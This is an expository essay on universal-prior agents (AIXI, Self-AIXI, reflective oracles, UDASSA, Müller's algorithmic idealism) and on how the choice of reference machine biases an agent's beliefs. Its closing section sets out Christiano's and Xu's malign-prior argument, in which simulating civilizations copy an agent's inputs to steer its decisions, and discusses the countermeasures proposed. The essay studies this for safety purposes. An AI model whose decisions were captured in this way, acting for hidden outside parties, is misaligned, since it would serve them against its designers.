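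An agent that predicts its own actions can, however, distrust itself without good reason. In an example that Wyeth reports, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI plans to jump and then swim. Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. Self-AIXI then jumps only if ζ gives swimming a probability above 0.5. If its prior favors policies that sink, it stays ashore and never finds out that it would have swum. Its belief that it would probably sink is off-path and depends on the weights that the reference machine gives to policies.

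Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches that of AIXI under two main assumptions. The first is that the class of policies covered by ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. The second, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse the agent may do after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that this second assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it practically assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it will do well after such actions. He offered a clearer theorem instead but later marked it as broken.

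Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as an AIXI with the same prior over environments, so it does not reduce the influence of the reference machine. If that prior is dogmatic, Self-AIXI has the same reason as AIXI to leave its left arm alone.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

The assumption about Self-AIXI's own policy is an instance of the *grain of truth* condition from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs assign positive probability to what the others actually do. AIXI does not satisfy this condition when it interacts with another AIXI. No program can compute AIXI or even approximate its behavior from below, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside AIXI's hypothesis class. For the same reason, Joint AIXI is not guaranteed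 to learn to predict itself.

Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that enlarging the class changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best policies, which may again lie outside the class. The class must already contain the best policies for beliefs about that same class.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a tool for building such an agent. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a machine T, given a particular input, outputs a particular symbol with a probability above some fraction p. T may consult the same oracle. For every machine and input, each symbol must have a number q, and these numbers must add up to one. The oracle answers yes when p is below the symbol's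 q and no when p is above it. When they are equal, it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T will output A with probability above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle gave it with certainty. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, T outputs A exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

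An agent can then find the probability of its own next action without simulating itself. It asks whether the probability is above one half, then asks the same about one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and continues halving the range. After ten questions, it knows the probability to within about a thousandth.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a class of policies that includes all computable policies and the best policies for beliefs about the class itself. It also shows that the class contains a version of Self-AIXI that adds some randomness to its choices, so the first assumption behind Self-AIXI's convergence can be met.

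Their oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge to its answers, though we can never tell how close a guess is. The program lists all possible questions and starts with a rough answer to the first. At stage k, it has answered the first k questions with multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines in those questions for k steps to check that nothing contradicts the answers. It then adds a question and refines the old answers by at most 2^(−k−1). If no consistent refinement exists, it returns to an earlier stage and tries another refinement. It can return to each stage only finitely often, so every answer converges. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had done this in 2016 for machines with two output symbols, and the new version allows any finite number.

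With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include environments that contain agents of its own kind. Wyeth and colleagues prove that when players use Thompson sampling, the probability that they act almost optimally against one another tends to one, even if they start without knowing the game or that other players exist. The result holds for any prior whose weights are all positive, sum to one and can be estimated to any precision. The machine and the oracle can therefore both affect how long such an agent takes to act well, but not whether it eventually does.

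### The oracle as a second arbitrary choice

Reflective oracles leave no missing probability. If a machine gives two symbols probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the oracle has to distribute the remaining 0.1 between them, and different oracles may do so differently. An agent with an oracle, like one with a normalized mixture, is therefore certain that another percept will follow. But when its hypotheses produce no further output, its expectations about that percept depend on the oracle.

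If a program runs forever without output and never consults the reflective oracle, the oracle can complete it into any environment, including one that no program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability measure is computable with a suitable reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them.

An oracle can also complete all silent programs of this kind in the same way. Suppose they hold 60 per cent of the initial weight on some machine. An oracle could turn them all into an environment that matches the robot's actual workshop until the robot moves its left arm, and then gives no reward forever. If the workshop is deterministic, nothing the robot experiences with its right arm lowers this weight. Even if the reference machine has no bias against the left arm, a robot that earns 0.5 per step with its right arm would then never try the left, because a trial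 would be worth at most 0.4.

Requiring the oracle to be limit-computable excludes some of these choices but leaves some arbitrariness. The result of the search depends on the order in which it lists the questions, and on which refinement it picks at the many stages where several are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues leave open to what extent reflective oracles are a unique solution to the grain-of-truth problem. They prove, however, that every probability measure a program can estimate to any chosen precision remains available whichever reflective oracle is used. If the robot's true environment is of this kind, that environment keeps positive weight, and the robot still learns to predict the results of its actions.

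Another difficulty with several agents is that the proofs assume they all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for unrelated agents, but they consider it reasonable for an agent that models itself, since that agent only has to use the same oracle for its beliefs about its own policy and about its environment.

### Agents that resemble one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the joint predictions of Joint AIXI with a grain of truth. It calls joint hypotheses *universes* because each contains both the agent and its surroundings. Its agents update their weights on these universes using actions as well as percepts. The grain of truth can come from a reflective oracle or from a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query.

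One of its results is that a Solomonoff prior always implies positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, so learning about one gives the agent information about the other. This is because universes in which the two share parts are simpler to describe. Suppose the robot's control software takes 1,000 bits and a second robot works in the same room. If the second robot runs unrelated software of the same length, describing the universe takes another 1,000 bits. If it runs a copy, the description needs only a short instruction to reuse the first program. The prior therefore strongly favors copies, and the robot expects similar machines to do what it does.

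The amount of information, and what it is about, still depend on the reference machine. On some machines, a short program could combine the robot's software with a copy of itself, with an opponent that always does the opposite, or with a workshop where left-arm commands are ruinous. The result is about the prior, so it would hold even if the robot's software and its surroundings had nothing in common.

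Wyeth reaches a similar view by comparing a joint mixture with a pair of separate mixtures for policy and environment, all using the same reflective oracle. Their probabilities for any history agree up to a constant factor, so he concludes that the choice between them is "essentially just an inductive bias". An agent that starts with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't. If the constant is 2^c, their total log loss in predicting the history differs by at most c bits. But this limit applies only to what actually happens, and does little to constrain predictions about actions that the agent rejects.

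A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the gap. In each round, two robots simultaneously cooperate or defect. Both earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one robot considers two hypotheses: the other robot is its copy and always makes the same move, or the other robot always cooperates. Let P be the probability it gives to the copy hypothesis, and assume each of its own moves is equally likely under both hypotheses. Cooperating earns 0.6 either way. Defecting earns 0.3 if the other is a copy and 1 if not, which averages to 1 − 0.7P. The robot therefore cooperates if P is above about 0.57.

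On a machine that favors the copy by 4 to 1, P is 0.8 and our robot cooperates. The other robot cooperates too, as both hypotheses predicted, so P never changes. This is true even if the other robot would have cooperated anyway, in which case ours could have earned 1 each time by defecting. On a machine that favors the independent robot by 4 to 1, our robot defects. If the other robot is in fact a copy, it defects too, and our robot corrects its mistake after one round.

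*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes two kinds of stable outcome. Each agent responds optimally to its beliefs about how similar the others are to it in a subjective embedded equilibrium, and to how similar they really are in an embedded equilibrium. Agents with a grain of truth provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but need further conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium. A robot that keeps cooperating with an opponent it wrongly takes for a copy of itself has reached only the subjective kind.

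AIXI seems able to cooperate in this way too, although the paper presents such cooperation as out of reach for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. AIXI's hypotheses include an environment in which the other player's move follows from AIXI's, much as the reward followed from the action in Wyeth and Hutter's example. If the universal machine gives that environment enough weight, AIXI cooperates. It would wrongly believe that its move caused the other player's, when the moves match because the players are alike, but no percept could reveal the mistake.

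Conditioning on one's own actions is also difficult when an action is very unlikely. Wyeth asks what happens if a self-predicting agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of what it will do. A universal mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, but Wyeth leaves open how it would behave as these probabilities approach zero. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 that its computer is sound rather than damaged. A sound computer would move the left arm with probability 2^(−20), and a damaged one with probability one half. Conditioning on a command to the left arm changes the odds to 512 to 1 that the computer is damaged. The robot would then judge the command almost entirely by what it expects to happen to a damaged robot, and that expectation depends largely on the universal machine's weights.

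A grain of truth does not protect an agent against dogmatic priors either. Let J now be the joint mixture of an agent with a reflective oracle, and consider a universe that copies J, including its probabilities for the robot's own commands, until the robot moves its left arm, and then gives zero reward forever. The oracle's class contains this universe, so, as in the mixing lemma, one can give it nearly all of the initial weight. In the earlier example, a command to the left arm was evidence against the threat because the threat hypothesis had made that command improbable. Here this universe gives the command the same probability as J does, so sending it would not be evidence against the threat. If the weight left for J is small enough, the robot never moves its left arm and correctly predicts that it never will.

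## Where in the world the agent takes its data to come from

The hypotheses in the previous sections differed in what the robot's commands do, but in all of them its percepts came from one camera in one workshop. AIXI does not start out knowing where its camera is. If the world contains many workshops with similar robots, a program that simulates the world must also specify which robot's data to output. The code that does this is called a pointer, and its length, like that of any program, depends on the reference machine.

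### Why a universe alone predicts nothing

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, asked what a theory of the whole universe must contain before anyone can use it to make predictions. His most extreme example is a "universe" consisting of the whole numbers written one after another in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program generates this endless string, which contains every finite string of bits and therefore a complete recording of our universe. But to predict what comes next, an observer must know where in the string that recording lies, and stating the position takes about as many bits as the recording itself.

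Hutter therefore defines a complete theory as a pair of programs. One program, q, generates a universe. The other, s, takes that universe as input and extracts the data of one observer, such as a video camera on a robot. Among the pairs that reproduce all the data so far, he selects the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s).

If the universe involves chance, he adds the number of bits needed to record how the chance events turned out. In the terms introduced earlier, q is the world and s is the read-out. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls this approach Hutter observer localization.

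A longer read-out can be worthwhile if it allows a simpler world. In the Sun-centered model of the planets, for example, s has to convert positions around the Sun into what an astronomer on a moving Earth sees. Hutter prefers this model if it shortens q by more than it lengthens s. The string of whole numbers fails the same test because its very short q requires a very long s.

Because only the total length counts, one can also move information from q to the pointer. Hutter considers a single program that runs all programs in turn and so generates every computable universe. The pointer then has to pick out our universe from this collection, which takes about as many bits as q did. The pointer now specifies our laws of nature as well as our location, and the total length grows only by a constant.

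To justify choosing the shortest pair, Hutter assumes that an observer is equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length L. If the shortest program that fits the data has l bits, about 2^(L−l) of these programs begin with it and behave identically, because the machine never reads the rest. Each extra bit in the shortest program therefore halves this number. Hutter does this count only for observers who see their entire universe and so need no pointer, but it works the same way for s. Although the assumption treats all programs equally, the result still depends on the choice of machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

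Unlike Hutter's rule, AIXI keeps every pair that fits the data. If one pointer is one bit shorter than another, Hutter's rule selects the shorter one outright, whereas AIXI gives it only twice the weight.

### The length of a pointer

Picking one of N equally accessible sites takes log₂ N bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits select the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits select one person among seven billion, for a total of 111. One site among 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, takes

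log₂ 10⁸⁰ = 80 × log₂ 10 ≈ 266 bits.

Hutter guesses that a straightforward program for the known laws of physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might need only a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. He concludes that locating an observer takes very few bits compared with the differences in predictive power between theories. That is reasonable when the theories have different laws. But if two hypotheses describe the same world and differ only in where the data come from, the world program q is the same in both, and the pointers alone determine the initial odds.

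Hutter's observer only watches, whereas a robot's hypothesis also has to specify where its commands enter the world. Once the program has located the camera, it can describe the motor's position relative to the camera, and picking out one wire among 1,000 nearby takes 10 bits. The robot can test this part of the pointer by moving its arm, because a hypothesis that takes the picture from one workshop but sends the commands to another generally predicts that the picture won't respond. It is harder to test where the camera and the motor are as a pair.

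Some sites take more bits to specify than others. With the marking scheme described earlier, an index of n bits takes 2n + 1 bits, so the third entry in a list takes 5 bits, while an entry with a 75-bit index takes 151. Places near the top of a simple list therefore start with a great advantage, which a simulator could exploit by making its simulations easy to find.

### Weighing moments of experience

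Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed applying universal weights directly to experiences. Finney (2005) summarized the idea in *UD + ASSA*. It is now usually called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Its basic unit is the observer-moment, which *Summary of UDASSA* defines as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain a perceptible change. The weight of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal machine produces it from a random program. Under UDASSA, people should reason as if their present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments according to these weights.

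Finney suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. This is the same division as in Hutter's theory. Finney argued that both parts can be short compared with a program that contains all the details of one observer.

UDASSA assigns weight to single moments, so its pointers must also specify a time. Picking one second out of a year takes about 25 bits. AIXI assigns weight to whole histories, and a single pointer can follow the same camera throughout. In both theories, the weights of identical copies add up. If a world contains 1,024 copies of an observer, each with a 30-bit pointer, their combined weight equals that of one observer with a 20-bit pointer.

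Finney acknowledged that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, but considered the distribution attractive because switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor. King and Ravid (2023), in *UDASSA*, similarly note that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other method of sampling observers has a limit that depends only on the other method's complexity. These limits can still be very large when an agent is deciding which of two places its data come from.

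Dai later abandoned the proposal, partly because of this arbitrariness. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he objected that an objective measure would require one universal machine to be uniquely suitable, and that nobody knew what a justification for such a choice would look like. He had tried replacing program length with the length of a definition in set theory, but then had to ask which version of set theory to use. He suggested treating the weights as expressing how much a person cares about different outcomes, in which case they may be subjective. AIXI can't use this solution because it maximizes only the rewards in its own stream of percepts, and it needs the weights to forecast that stream.

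The mailing-list discussion *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007) considered whether people should build arrows pointing at themselves so that a search program could find them more easily. Dai replied that UDASSA might imply that people should want such an arrow to exist, but not that they should spend resources on it. In AIXI, a percept cannot depend on later actions, so no hypothesis can use an arrow the robot has not yet built to determine whose data the robot has received so far.

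### Two places with the same data

Suppose the robot's world contains two workshops, A and B, built to the same plan in different cities. The robot's data so far would have been the same in either. Both hypotheses use the same program for the world, and on the ordinary machine U the pointer to each workshop is 20 bits long, so the robot gives even odds to being in A or B.

Now let V be a machine with a 5-bit shortcut to A. The shortcut uses up 1/32 of all possible pointers, so some other places need longer pointers than before, but B can keep its 20 bits. A's pointer is now 15 bits shorter than B's, and the odds in favor of A are 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1.

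No shared history can correct this bias, since both hypotheses assign the same probability to every percept in it. Experimenting doesn't help either, because both workshops respond to the robot's commands in the same way. If the two streams of data never differ, the bias does no harm, as with the building and its mirror image.

The bias matters when the streams diverge. Suppose a surge will hit the power supply at B, but not at A, at noon tomorrow and destroy the robot if it is still plugged in. Unplugging reduces the robot's expected value by 0.01, and being destroyed reduces it by 0.5. Unplugging is therefore worthwhile if the probability of being at B is above 2 per cent.

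| Machine | Pointer to A | Pointer to B | Probability of the surge | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 bits | 20 bits | 50% | Unplug |
| Shortcut to A | 5 bits | 20 bits | 0.003% | Stay plugged in |
| Shortcut to B | 20 bits | 5 bits | 99.997% | Unplug |

One percept is enough to establish where the robot is, whatever the odds were before. If it is unplugged and its meter shows a surge, it must be at B. If the meter shows nothing, it must be at A. A system that only made predictions would therefore be wrong only briefly, and its loss would be limited. But the robot has to decide before noon whether to stay plugged in. If it is at B and its reference machine has a shortcut to A, it stays plugged in, and the surge destroys it just when the evidence would have corrected its belief.

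If the places differ only in how often something happens, the correction takes longer. Suppose that after noon a delivery arrives each day with probability 0.8 at B and 0.4 at A. Each delivery doubles the odds of B, and each day without one triples the odds of A. A robot at B gains about half a bit of evidence for B per day on average, so it needs about a month to cancel the 15 bits.

Hutter considers the details of the universal machine unimportant because his conclusions typically don't depend on them. But the robot's choice does depend on them, and V is not a strange machine. U needs little more than the 20-bit pointer to A to describe V, so a rule that admits only machines with short translation programs would admit V. The 15 bits that decide the robot's choice are less than two characters of ordinary text. A designer might not notice the shortcut, because a workshop can be third in a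 list ordered by date of construction but far down in one ordered by location.

### Müller's restriction to what all machines agree on

The physicist Markus Müller accepts that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, so he limits his theory's predictions to those that are the same for every such machine. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) represents an observer by a string of bits x, which contains everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not. The string grows one bit at a time, and the chance that the next bit is b is P_U(b | x), where P_U is the normalized universal mixture for a machine U. Anyone may choose U but must then keep it fixed.

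Müller, who had earlier searched for a best machine, now regards the remaining disagreement as a feature of nature. He explains this in an imagined conversation between physicists. One defends quantum theory, which gives only probabilities for the results of some experiments, but objects to a theory that doesn't even fix the probabilities. A character called the Gambler replies that nature may not contain enough structure to determine those probabilities, just as it doesn't contain enough to determine the results of single quantum measurements.

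Müller later called the theory algorithmic idealism. In *Realism about the external world*, he defends it against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who holds that a physical world exists independently of observers. On Müller's view, an observer is a pattern with no location in any world. A world and a pointer appear only in a theorem about what the observer should expect.

In any computable world, including one that involves chance, a program can track one growing string of bits, such as a camera's memory. The world and the program together define a computable probability measure μ over strings. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the difference between P_U(b | x) and μ(b | x) tends to zero as x grows. The observer's data then increasingly look as if they come from that place in that world. The proof combines the usual convergence of predictions with the fact that the universal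 mixture gives every event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under μ.

Suppose the program for the world with the two workshops takes 1,000 bits. On U, the theorem gives each place a probability of at least 2^(−1,020), and on V it gives A at least 2^(−1,005). Both places have a nonzero probability on every machine, and an observer whose data come from either place will learn to predict those data, but the relative probabilities differ from machine to machine.

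The theorem also doesn't show what *Realism about the external world* suggests, that observers will probably find themselves in a simple world. It gives a separate lower limit on the probability of each world, and these limits can be extremely small. Müller doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable law.

Convergence also requires enough data. Müller argues informally that a world and a location can't determine an observer's chances while the observer's string is much simpler than the world and location. A robot with a 500-bit history can't yet rely on a hypothesis of 1,020 bits, because a program that lists the history and then continues differently may be much shorter. Müller calls such an observer a "probabilistic zombie" in the world of anyone who watches it, because the future they see for it doesn't match its own chances.

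Müller concedes that, at any fixed time, the choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability between zero and one. On his view, the robot's chance of meeting the surge at noon therefore has no single correct value, but the robot still has to decide whether to unplug. *Realism about the external world* advises choosing a universal prior long before an unusual situation arises and updating it on everything one learns. This prevents people from choosing a machine to suit the question. But if one designer chose U years ago and another chose V, their robots still disagree by a factor of 32,768 on the morning of the surge.

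### Observers formed by chance

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving matter, complete with false memories. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, such brains may vastly outnumber ordinary observers. *Realism about the external world* discusses Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to being each of the observers whose situations are indistinguishable from one's own. If most observers are Boltzmann brains, this principle implies that we probably are too. But then our memories are probably false, including what we remember of the physics that led to this conclusion.

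Müller imagines Bob, who lives on an ordinary planet, and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in exactly Bob's state, each about to have some bizarre experience. If the odds depended on the number of brains, a bizarre experience would be 10⁹⁰ times as likely as an ordinary one. Müller argues that they depend instead on how easily a program can produce Bob's state.

He considers two programs for finding a Boltzmann brain. The first scans the universe in a simple order until it finds an observer. It is short, but that observer is extremely unlikely to have exactly Bob's memories. The second looks specifically for a fluctuation in Bob's state. It is certain to succeed, but it is very long because it must contain a full description of that state. The program that follows Bob on his planet avoids both problems because the planet's history explains most of what he remembers.

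A calculation shows why the number of brains drops out. Suppose that matching Bob's state by luck is as hard as guessing n coin flips. One fluctuation in 2ⁿ then succeeds. Since 10⁹⁰ is about 2²⁹⁹, a universe with that many successes needs about 2^(n+299) fluctuations, and a pointer to any one of them takes n + 299 bits. The 2²⁹⁹ successful fluctuations therefore have a total weight of

2²⁹⁹ × 2^(−(n+299)) = 2^(−n).

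A larger universe would contain more copies of Bob, but pointing to each one would take more bits, and the two effects cancel. If n is 1,000,000 and the ordinary explanation takes 100,000 bits, including those that specify all the chance events in Bob's life, the odds favor the planet by about 2^900,000 to 1.

Another machine, V, could reverse this conclusion if its designer added a 5-bit shortcut to one of the matching fluctuations, but U would then need about a million bits to describe V. The conclusion therefore holds on every machine whose translation lengths to and from U add up to much less than 900,000 bits, or about 110 kilobytes. It doesn't hold on every universal machine, so for any fixed state of Bob it fails a strict application of Müller's own test.

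*Realism about the external world* allows for this by restricting the theory to observers with a large amount of data. It compares the restriction to approximations in physics that work only when some quantity is small, although nobody defines exactly how small. If one fixes the machine first, each further day of ordinary life adds to the planet's advantage, which eventually exceeds any compiler constant. Neither of the robot's two workshops can gain such an advantage while their data stay the same.

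McQueen objects, using Müller's own example of an insect that crawls over the edge of a table. Müller says the insect's state may contain enough information to predict the fall even if the insect is unaware of the edge. McQueen argues that a Boltzmann brain's state should likewise contain signs of the chaos around it. The brain's disintegration would then be predictable, and Müller would have no reason to call it improbable. Leaving such signs out of the brain's state to avoid this result would be arbitrary.

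Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains in a given state have surroundings independent of that state, because chance produced both separately. Such a brain therefore contains no useful information about what will happen to it next. This answers the objection for typical Boltzmann brains, but not for an unusual one whose outer layers have already begun to heat up. Müller and McQueen agree that the theory still has to explain how observers should form expectations when they know only part of their own state. AIXI avoids this difficulty because it has the complete history of percepts on which it bases its forecasts.

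### One brain with two successors

McQueen also uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which surgeons divide a brain and each half lives on in a new body. On McQueen's reading in *Realism about the external world*, algorithmic idealism gives the patient a chance of about 0.5 of becoming each successor, because the two continuations are about equally compressible.

These chances depend on the choice of machine. "About equally compressible" means only that the two program lengths differ by no more than some constant. Suppose that "follow the left half" and "follow the right half" both take 20 bits on U. A machine that shortens the first to 5 bits gives the patient a 99.997 per cent chance of waking up as the left successor. By the mixing lemma, almost any other chance is also possible on some machine. So by Müller's standard, 0.5 is not a prediction of his theory. His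 reply to McQueen doesn't depend on it, and he says of a similar case that the successors' chances will generally differ.

Equal chances reappear in a weaker form if the splitting continues, because successors then accumulate a long record of past splits, which a single split can't provide. Suppose a machine gives the rule "always left" odds of 1,024 to 1 over the rule "left or right at random". After ten splits there are 1,024 successors, and only one of them has gone left every time. For that successor, the odds of "always left" have risen to about a million to 1. All the others have gone right at least once, which refutes the rule. As the number of splits grows, nearly all records become irregular, and a successor with a typical record comes to expect left and right equally on any machine chosen in advance.

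McQueen uses the divided brain mainly to ask what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is a real thing that moves from one state to the next, it can enter only one of the two bodies, leaving the other without one. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them. Parfit could appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's patterns aren't located in space or time. Memory doesn't single out one series either, because the states that remember a given state continue it in every possible way.

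Müller answers that his theory needs no selves. Both successors are equally conscious, and the probability describes what the patient can expect. He points out that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. He and McQueen both acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and count the results together, but no outside observer can check which successor a patient "became". They agree that the meaning of the probabilities needs further work.

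AIXI faces the same question when it has to act before being copied. Its definition assumes a single stream of percepts and doesn't specify what happens if someone copies the agent. Suppose the designers are about to copy the robot's control computer into two new robots, one in a left room and one in a right room, and then switch off the original. Beforehand, the robot can leave its only spare battery in one of the rooms. Hypotheses that follow either copy fit its history equally well. On U, it has no reason to prefer one room to the other. On the machine with the shortcut, it leaves the battery in the left room, so the copy in the right room has no spare.

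## Whether the agent believes its inputs come from a simulation

The two workshops in the last section had the same data only because someone had built them to the same plan. AIXI also considers hypotheses in which the inhabitants of another universe deliberately copy the robot's data. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that such hypotheses probably hold most of a universal prior's weight whenever someone uses the prior to make an important decision. A prior with this property is now called "malign", as in Mark Xu's later exposition, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

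### A universe that copies the robot's data

Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes life may evolve and form a civilization. If its scientists discovered that their laws are simple, they would know that programs simulating their universe have considerable weight in many universal priors, and that some of these programs output whatever is written in certain easily specified places. If the civilization wants influence elsewhere, it can look for agents that make important decisions with such a prior, work out what data they have received, and write the same data in those places. When an agent reaches its decision, the civilization continues the data in a way that serves its aims.

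Suppose the robot must install one of two programs, X or Y, on the computers of a large factory. In its actual workshop, X would earn 0.5 per step from then on and Y would earn 1. The inhabitants of the other universe want X. They copy the robot's data up to the installation, then give high rewards if it installed X and none if it installed Y. If AIXI gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its inputs come from this simulation, it installs X.

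The belief that its inputs come from a simulation is a belief about the agent's interface. Under this hypothesis, the world is a universe with inhabitants, and the read-out takes the agent's data from the place where they write instead of from a camera. Nobody has to build or run that universe. Christiano, who restated his argument in 2021 in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, describes the inhabitants as imagined or reasoned about, not simulated. For AIXI, they are part of a program in its mixture, and only the program's weight matters.

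### Comparing the program lengths

Let L be the length in bits of the shortest ordinary program for the robot's data. Suppose this program uses 1,000 bits to specify the robot's world and 300 to specify the read-out from its camera, so L is 1,300.

The simulation program specifies a simpler universe and a location that is easier to describe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. He allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

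The program also needs bits to determine what the inhabitants do. They could copy many agents, and only some of the ways their history could go lead them to copy this robot. Suppose they choose a stream of data at random, in proportion to its weight in the universal prior, but consider only streams on which important decisions depend. If those streams together hold a fraction 2^(−k) of the prior's weight, the chance of choosing the robot's stream is

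2^(−L) / 2^(−k) = 2^(−(L−k)),

and the choice costs L − k bits. Let c be the cost of everything else, including the inhabitants' decision to write data at all. The two lengths are then

ordinary: L

simulation: c + L − k

The simulation program is shorter if k is greater than c. In the table, the first two simulation entries follow Xu's estimate, and the other figures are invented.

| Part of the program | Ordinary | Simulation, k = 200 | Simulation, k = 100 |
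|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1,000 | 112 | 112 |
| Location of the data | 300 | 16 | 16 |
| Inhabitants' decision to write there | none | 22 | 22 |
| Choice of the robot's data | none | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Total bits | 1,300 | 1,250 | 1,350 |

The odds that the robot's data come from the inhabitants are about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favor when k = 200 and 10¹⁵ to 1 against when k = 100.

Wyeth, who at first rejected Christiano's argument, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why k might be large. A universal prior doesn't favor data that reach an agent over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an ordinary program needs bits to point to a robot's sensor. The inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they never consider the dust.

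Xu's own estimate of the saving is far larger. He guesses that it takes at least a megabyte of information to specify that an agent is using a universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. But k cannot exceed L, because the robot's stream is one of the important streams and has a weight of 2^(−L). If Hutter is right that the laws of physics fit into about 16,000 bits, then L and k are both around two kilobytes, unless the program must also record a great many chance events.

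### Guessing which machine is in use

The reference machine affects every entry in the table. Xu reports that the shortest known programs for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, whereas a difference of 50 bits decided the example.

Xu uses the smallest figure because the inhabitants can concentrate on agents whose machine gives their universe a short program. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, which adds 20 to 30 bits to k. If one decision in a thousand is important, that adds another ten bits.

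The inhabitants can't observe which universal machine the agent uses, but they can infer something about it from their own physics. Christiano imagines a civilization that discovers its physical laws are those of a Turing machine with 22 states. From simulating other civilizations, it knows that about one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. Those priors would give its universe a high weight, so it directs its efforts at the civilizations that use them.

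A designer who knew enough could decide in advance whether the agent believes its inputs come from a simulation. By the mixing lemma, some universal machine has a ten-bit program for the robot's actual environment. L is then ten, k is at most ten, and the simulation hypothesis can't dominate the agent's beliefs. Another universal machine has an equally short program for the inhabitants' version of events. Christiano's argument therefore can't hold for every universal machine. It concerns machines that people would choose without already knowing which world they are in.

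The designers might be able to protect the robot by choosing an obscure machine. Xu considers letting very precise historical data determine the choice. Suppose a century of rainfall records selects one of 2⁶⁰ machines, each with its own set of easily specified places. Inhabitants who don't know the records have to guess where to write, which adds as many as 60 bits to c and would reverse the 50-bit advantage in the table.

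But the rainfall records are part of the robot's world. The inhabitants have to reconstruct that world in detail to copy the robot's camera images, and once they have, they can look up the records. Obscurity therefore helps mainly against inhabitants who could hardly have copied the data anyway. An obscure machine also gives short programs to some universes that need long ones on the ordinary machine, and those universes may have inhabitants too. Xu adds that civilizations in different universes might coordinate, in which case none of them would need to know the machine in advance. On balance, an obscure machine seems to shift the advantage to different inhabitants more than it removes it.

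### Writing in the right place

Cohen, who also helped to design Mentee, doubts that the inhabitants could control the output. He models each hypothesis as a Turing machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on it affects the universe, and the inhabitants cannot learn by experiment which events lead to output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0 in that situation.

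Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to be right very often. Few read-outs would pick out their signals, but even fewer would pick out one particular camera whose builders didn't try to make it easy to find. The inhabitants can also use many places, for example by building a quadrillion cameras, arranging clumps of matter the size of stars, or encoding the data in the most energetic events in their universe. If they use two frequencies of light for 0 and 1 and the read-out swaps them, every bit in the string is flipped. The robot's past data then rule out that program, so it doesn't harm the inhabitants' plan.

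This reply seems right as far as it goes, since only the comparison with the ordinary pointer matters. Cohen's objection is also weaker for an agent that acts, because AIXI's hypotheses specify how actions are written into a universe as well as how observations are read out of it. The robot's commands would therefore appear in the inhabitants' universe as unexplained changes at some location. The inhabitants could notice these changes, although the program would also have to specify where they occur.

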